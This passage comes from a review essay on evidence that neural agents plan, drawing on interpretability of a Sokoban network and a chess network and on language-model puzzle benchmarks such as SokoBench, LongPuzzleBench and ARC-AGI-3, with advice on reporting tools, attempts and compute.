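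The team then stopped the path channels from carrying over information from the previous step, but still let the network recompute them from the picture. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The agent evidently relies heavily on routes it worked out in earlier steps.

The network builds these routes in stages. Suppose a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right.

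- Filters that respond to the picture place the first marks beside the box and the target.
- Other filters extend each route by a square or so at a time. A "down" mark leads to another "down" mark on the square below, and backward versions of these filters extend the route from the target in the same way. Weaker filters allow turns, so routes tend to stay straight until something blocks them.
- Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which stop a route from running through them. At a dead end, the negative numbers travel back along the route through the same filters and erase its last steps. This leaves room for another route.
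- If several directions compete on one square, each suppresses the others until the strongest remains.

A separate set of channels holds moves planned for later and is not part of this competition, so two boxes' routes can cross the same square at different times.

The researchers tested the competition between routes in a level where two routes were equally short. Both appeared in the path channels at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes remained. They also found the extending filters and the competition in four other separately trained networks.

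The mechanism answers part of the 2024 objection, since the network holds rival routes at the same time and selects between them. It is less clear whether it compares their values when it selects. The numbers in the path channels don't reflect a route's length, although every extra step reduces the reward. The network usually prefers the shorter route only because it connects the box and target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

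Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly we read "evaluate". The network checks where routes lead, since it removes those that run into obstacles, but it does not seem to estimate how good each complete plan would be and choose the best, as a chess program does. This is closer to planning as Bush and colleagues describe it than to search as the 2024 paper defines it.

The filters are local rules that the network applies repeatedly, like dead-end filling in mazes. Unlike dead-end filling, they build a route for a particular box, remove parts that cannot work, and feed the result into the choice of move. Heuristics and planning are therefore not entirely separate in this network, because it plans by repeating simple rules.

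Taufeeque and colleagues make stronger claims in the full paper's discussion than in the abstract published for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm" and "part of a learned transition model", meaning part of a model of how moves change the board. In the discussion, they present the network as proof that "mesa-optimizers" (AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning) exist, and say it has a learned value function. The abstract's wording fits the evidence better, because the supposed values do not account for length and a fifth of the channels remain unexplained.

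Reading the channels directly also gave better control over the agent than the probes had. Edits to the player's channels changed its move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe on the same lenient count. For boxes, the rise from 82.5% to 86.3% is within the margins of error. The team says the probes did worse because they used channels that vary with the plan but do not influence the move.

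### The ResNet

Internal evidence is especially useful for the ResNet, which cannot use thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box probe on the activations of all the network's layers together, and it reached an F1 score of 84.5%. The best probe on a single layer reached 63.9%. Accuracy rose over the first few layers, which suggests that the network builds its plan from layer to layer. The plan did not improve during an attempt, as expected of a network without memory.

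They describe this as a causal representation of a plan, but their ResNet results cover only prediction. Bush and colleagues did edit the activations of a deeper ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. They redirected both the player and the boxes once they made the edits four times as strong.

The edits worked very well at the first block, although the box probes were most accurate around the tenth block and the player probes around the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a plan early and then refines it. An edit this early might instead change how the network represents the board, for example by making a square look blocked, and the network might then plan around that square.

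They call the ResNet results preliminary, but the two studies together make it likely that this kind of network also forms plans that affect its moves.

### A chess network that finds a move and then drops it

Evidence from inside the network can also show that an agent had the right answer on a test it failed. The clearest case comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The program normally uses the network to guide a tree search, but the study tested the network alone, with a single pass through its 15 layers for each position.

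They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network while it processed the original. If the network then rated the correct move lower, the activations they had replaced held information the network needed.

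One important square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Changing the activations on that square in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move, by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing them on most other squares had far less effect. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy. The network therefore represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one, at least in puzzles it solves.

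Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles the same network fails. To see which move it favoured partway through, they switched off the contributions of the later layers and passed the result to the output. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favoured the correct move at an earlier layer but finally output a different one. Some of these puzzles were checkmates in two moves.

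In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last stage of computation, which suggests that it hadn't just ranked first in one of the many layers by luck. The look-ahead was also still working. A probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the link that carried this information back to the first move made the correct move less likely.

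The later layers seem to override the answer because they favour safe moves. The solution gave up material in 87.3% of the dropped puzzles, and the network usually replaced that solution with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in one layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Part of that recovery may have come from bolder play in general, which tends to work in chess puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Across that set, it gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. The experiment still shows that a preference for safety helped keep the network from playing moves it had already found.

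An agent that fails a behavioural test may still have the ability being tested. When a Sokoban agent fails a level, it may have had no plan, a bad plan or a good plan that it did not follow. Researchers could separate these cases by decoding the agent's plan at each round of computation up to the push that made the level unsolvable, and checking whether the plan ever contained a workable route.

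## Testing language models whose training data is unknown

The tests on held-out levels all relied on researchers choosing the training levels. This is impossible with most language models, because nobody outside the developer can say which levels, solutions or walkthroughs were in the training data. Boxoban has been public since 2018, so any part of it may have been included. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test material in training data.

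A model that has read a level together with its solution can answer from memory, while one that has read only general advice, such as keeping boxes out of corners, still has to apply it to each level. Contamination usually raises scores, so failures are easier to interpret than successes. But it can lower scores when a test puzzle resembles a familiar one with a different answer, as in the altered riddles.

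### Substitutes for a held-out set

Without access to the training data, researchers can generate fresh levels, keep levels or whole games private, or change the rules.

| Substitute | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly generated levels | Recall of the exact level and its solution | Near-copies, and advice or solver programs for a familiar game |
| Private levels or games | Training on the test, and tuning an agent to it | Similarity to public puzzles, and leaks during testing |
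| New rules | Solutions and advice specific to a known game | Habits from other games, and failure to work out the rules |

New levels are most useful if researchers generate them after the model's training has ended. Even then, they may nearly copy older levels, as new one-box levels like those of Shi and colleagues would.

A private set also prevents developers from adjusting an agent until it does well on the test. But it becomes less private with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the puzzles to the developer's servers.

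Changing the game's rules alters the test most, since solutions to the old game may no longer work. It also tests whether skill transfers to a different game, and an agent can improve at one game without improving at others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on one of four text-based tasks, including Sokoban, and tested them on the other three. In their preliminary experiments, scores on the training task rose while scores on the unseen tasks fell.

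### Corridors of different lengths

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses generated levels that leave out almost everything that makes Sokoban difficult. Each level is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between. The player solves it by walking towards the target, so difficulty depends only on the corridor's length. Lengths run from 5 to 100 squares in steps of 5, each in four orientations.

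The paper's methods section lists the models as DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5, but the results refer to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. Each model received the instructions, one worked example and the level as text, and had to write out the whole solution without seeing the board change. Accuracy declined when levels needed more than about 25 moves and almost collapsed in the longest corridors.

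A corridor requires no planning, because moving towards the target is correct at every step. The model only has to know when to stop, which means counting the squares in a long row of identical characters. A small chance of miscounting at each square would produce the observed decline, and Monti and colleagues consider counting the main cause. Miscounting could therefore explain the decline without the fundamental limit on planning ahead that they also suggest it reveals.

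The researchers also gave GPT-5-mini access to a planning program. They supplied the rules of Sokoban in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, so the model had to describe only the particular level in PDDL. A solver then found the shortest solution.

This helped modestly, and accuracy fell more slowly with length. Syntax errors occurred only seven times in 320 runs. In many of the failures, the model described a corridor that was too short, so the solver returned a correct solution to the wrong level. The remaining problem is probably not planning, since the solver plans perfectly and did not fix it.

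Without the solver, GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well on corridors about 50 squares long, which may be a sign of contamination. Monti and colleagues suspect memorisation but could not confirm it. They had rotated the corridors to make recall less likely, but rotation also changes how hard a level is to read. Even with the solver, the model struggled with vertical corridors, where every square is on a new line of text.

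Liu and colleagues had a related problem with the format of Sokoban levels. Llama-3.1-8B made no meaningful progress when they trained it on levels written as grids of symbols, so they had to list the coordinates of the walls, box, player and target instead. A low score on a text grid may therefore measure how well a model reads the grid.

The figure of 25 moves describes three older models that had to write their answers without feedback. It is not a general limit, because models from autumn 2026 have solved much longer puzzles when they could see the board after each move.

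### Knowing the rules and planning with them

In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 agents on 114 levels from six puzzle games. The agents saw screenshots and played with clicks, drags and key presses. The levels form 16 objectives. Most objectives require solving several levels in order within an hour, so a level that the agent cannot solve blocks the later ones.

GPT-6 Astra completed 91.7% of the objectives, GPT-6 Sol 82.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 71.1%, with each game counting equally. Seven of the ten general-purpose models completed nothing above medium difficulty, and the four models specialised in using screens completed no objectives. A human player completed all 16.

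Length alone did not stop the best model, GPT-6 Astra. It finished the longest level of a game called Nut and Bolt after 65 changes to the stacks of nuts, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 restarts. But no agent completed the hard objective in another game, Bolt Unscrew, where screws hold boards in place.

In Bolt Unscrew, the player frees a board by moving its screws to empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole, and when no hole is left, the level is unsolvable. As in the Sokoban corridor with the tempting first push, a move that looks like progress can lose the level. No message appears when this happens, and the player's later moves stop working.

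Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested whether the agents failed because they had not worked out the rules. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card explaining the rules of each game and asked it at intervals to state them. With the card, the share of rules it stated correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 16 sessions it could state every rule by the end, but it still left levels unsolved in seven of them.

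So not knowing the rules explains only part of the failures. The completion figures measure the rest only roughly, because they include levels that the agent never reached. If the card would have helped on later levels but the agent was still stuck on an early one, the figures would not show the benefit. The researchers ran this experiment only on GPT-5.6 models, so it does not show how much the stronger GPT-6 Astra would gain from a card.

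The agents' stated reasons give more direct evidence of what went wrong. In 28 of 55 moves that made a Bolt Unscrew level unsolvable, the agent had predicted that the move would free a board, so it had considered a consequence of the move but got it wrong. An agent can know that a screw needs an empty hole and still fail because it misjudges which boards will come loose.

The agents also repeated their mistakes. Of the retries from the same starting position, 79% ended in the same dead end as before. This happened whether the agent had a full record of the failed attempt, a summary it had written itself or no record. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed missed clicks or incomplete observations and never mentioned that the holes had run out.

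Agents with no record of the earlier attempt could not have copied it, so they must have made the same misjudgement again. The researchers conclude that agents judge moves by visible progress instead of by the options those moves leave open. That would be a rule of thumb, but an agent that planned only a move or two ahead could make the same mistakes.

The training data may be contaminated, because a coding model reproduced the games and levels from screenshots and other references, and walkthroughs of some of the originals may be online. Contamination would make the successes harder to interpret, but it can hardly explain why an agent keeps returning to the same dead end.

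### Human-made games and plain search

Some puzzles that learned agents fail to solve are easy for a simple program. *PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) compared search, reinforcement learning and language models on about a dozen games designed by people. The games are written in PuzzleScript, a language that defines a puzzle by short rules about neighbouring squares. Basic Sokoban needs only one such rule, for pushing.

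The simplest search method was breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on. With a limit of a million positions, it solved every level in half of the games. It did poorly when the player could change almost any square on the board, because the number of possible positions grew too quickly.

The reinforcement-learning agents practised on the games' own levels for 5 million steps, so they did not need to generalise to new ones. They received rewards for getting closer to the winning condition, which often led them into traps. In one game, the player has to build stairs out of boulders to reach a door. Agents instead walked to a spot directly below the door and stayed there.

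The language models received the rules and the current board as text. OpenAI's o3-mini won all its runs in a game about sliding boulders and half its runs in Sokoban, but most models did poorly in most games. Search generally outperformed both the language models and the reinforcement-learning agents.

The comparison strongly favours search. A search program can examine a million positions and abandon any sequence of moves that fails. The language models had up to 100 moves per attempt, with no undo and no memory of their earlier moves. The models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, were also old, and Earle and colleagues say the results need updating.

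The search results are still useful as a baseline. If breadth-first search solves a puzzle in seconds, an agent that can run code may solve it the same way, so its success is weak evidence of how its network chooses moves.

PuzzleJAX also makes it easy to create games that no model has read about. One example from Earle and colleagues is "Okosban", in which the player pushes a crate by moving away from it. A model that relied on ordinary Sokoban advice would do badly, but one that planned using the stated rules could still succeed.

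### Success after many attempts

Letting a language model try a level many times gives it some of the advantages of search. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) studied which written solutions best prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and measured success on Sokoban levels with one, four and 64 attempts.

Two copies of OLMo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on 86,792 correct solutions each. One copy learned from solutions that reason in varied ways, for example by starting from the targets, following a corridor or checking whether a box would get stuck. The other learned from solutions that resembled each other. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning on 10,591 levels.

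The test used 500 held-out levels: 193 easy, 176 medium, 96 hard and 35 expert. With 64 attempts per level, the model trained on varied solutions solved 53.6% and the other solved 31.4%. The gap grew with the number of attempts. The gap is far too large to come from the choice of test levels. However, each score is from a single training run, so luck in training could have contributed.

The scores for fewer attempts come from the same 64 answers. If c of N answers to a level are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

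1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model solves a level in 4 of 64 attempts. Its estimated chance of success is 6% with one attempt and 23% with four, and the level counts as fully solved at 64.

Very different models can therefore look better or worse depending on the number of attempts. The table shows two imaginary ones.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | 64 attempts |
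|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the levels and never solves the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves each level 5% of the time | 5% | 19% | 96% |

Success within 64 attempts means the model produces a correct solution at least occasionally. Blind guessing is unlikely to explain this when the solution is long. If a level's only solution is four moves long, a player choosing directions at random has a 22% chance of finding it within 64 attempts. For a ten-move solution, the chance is below 0.01%.

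But such a success does not show that the model can tell its correct answer from its wrong ones, because the game checks each attempt. Together, the model and the game generate candidate plans, test them and keep one that works. This amounts to search, but the model may only be supplying the candidates. Without the game's checks, the model would have to choose one answer itself, and the one-attempt score is closer to what it could achieve that way.

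The total score also doesn't show which levels the models solved. The better model solved 268 of the 500, but 369 were easy or medium, so it could have reached this total without solving any hard or expert levels. Separate scores for each difficulty would be better evidence of planning. The researchers made sure that no pair of level and solution appeared in both the training and test data, but the same level could still appear in both with different solutions.

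### Games that don't explain their rules

In March 2026, the organisation ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of new games whose rules the player has to discover. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64×64 grid of colours and a set of legal actions, but no description of the objects, rules or goal.

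The score compares the number of actions the agent uses on each level with the number people use when they first play it. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. An agent that finds solutions by long trial and error therefore scores poorly, even if it eventually finishes.

Some of the games are public, and ARC Prize keeps others semi-private for official testing. Zeng and colleagues list the first three scores below. The last two are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

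| Model | Date in 2026 | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | 13.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | September | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept between moves | September | Semi-private | 99.9% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with its reasoning kept between moves. The winner of a separate contest for systems that run offline scored 72.56%.

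GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones. Contamination could cause such a gap, but so could easier public games. To separate the two, researchers could test a model whose training ended before the public games came out. If that model showed the same gap, the cause would probably be easier public games.

The low scores in July were also due in large part to how the test ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of two settings, which carry GPT-5.6's reasoning over from one move to the next and shorten the record of long games. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled.

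ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 98.6% with the other. The standard set-up resembles erasing a DRC's memory before every move, because the model has to rebuild any plan it did not write down.

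Astra is very unlikely to have earned its score by recalling stored solutions, unless the semi-private games leaked. The score is also good evidence of planning, because Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by trial and error. ARC Prize reports that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its actions, though written plans do not always reflect what drives a model's choices.

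Habits from other games may still help an agent guess what an unfamiliar object does. GPT-6 Astra's failure on hard Bolt Unscrew levels also suggests that its planning is less reliable in some games than its ARC-AGI-3 score implies.

### Agents that write and run a solver

Zeng and colleagues raised scores on the public games without changing the models. In their system, Schema, a model writes a program that simulates the game and checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far. The model then tests possible plans in the simulation before making real moves. Schema scored about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.33% in the official test.

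NVIDIA (2026) likewise reports that an agent system called AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%.

When an agent runs a program that tries out sequences of moves and returns one that wins, the system as a whole is searching. The network has to describe the position and the rules correctly, but it does not have to look ahead through the moves itself. Describing them is hard in a game that comes without instructions. The network's task is much easier in Sokoban, because a model can recall a standard search algorithm from its training and copy the level into it. A model can therefore solve an entirely new level with a memorised method.

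Researchers can measure code's contribution by testing the same model with and without it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this in LongPuzzleBench, and recorded the share of steps in which the agent only looked at the screen or made an ordinary move. The table shows four of the ten general-purpose models they tested.

| Model | Objectives completed without code | With code allowed | Steps with only looking or ordinary moves, when code was allowed |
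|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 80.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 88.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 76.1% | 17.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-6 Sol when both could run code, but worse when neither could. A ranking based only on the scores with code would therefore mislead readers about which model solves more puzzles without it.

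The difference between the two scores reflects more than search. Agents also used code to read screenshots pixel by pixel, and some gave up more often when code was available. On levels that agents solved both ways, playing mostly through code took 60% as long, so part of the gain came from finishing before the deadline.

Even without code, a language model can search by writing out alternatives in its reasoning and comparing them. Testing a model without tools therefore shows what it can do alone, but not whether it plans.

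### Recording tools, attempts and computing budget

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent had available. The test record should start with the exact model version, the date and the reasoning effort level, because providers can change a model without changing its name. It should also state how the agent received the board and what it could remember between moves, since both made large differences to the results of the tests above.

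Researchers should list the tools available to the agent and log which ones it used. The description "code allowed" covers both an agent that wrote a few notes to a file and one that ran a full search. Researchers should therefore log any program that tries out future moves and, if possible, the number of positions it examined.

The number of attempts should include restarts, undone moves and repeated runs. It also matters who picks the final answer. When a game scored below 80 in Schema's tests, Zeng and colleagues reran it with another model or a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. They disclosed this, but it means that luck in the reruns can raise the score but never lower it. Running every game the same number of times and also reporting the average would avoid this.

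The computing budget can include time, hardware, text generated and money. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 contest entry that ran without internet access on one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents saved confirmed rules and reusable scripts, so the limits applied to both playing and programming. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, which makes it easier to spot a system that does well mainly by spending more.

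Higher effort can cost less overall if the model needs fewer actions. With the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098 because it took fewer actions. Researchers should therefore report the total cost as well as the effort setting.

Testers should also run two baselines on the same levels: a player that moves at random, with as many attempts as the model had, and a breadth-first search with a stated limit on how many positions it can examine. If either does nearly as well as the model, the levels are too easy to be a useful test of planning.
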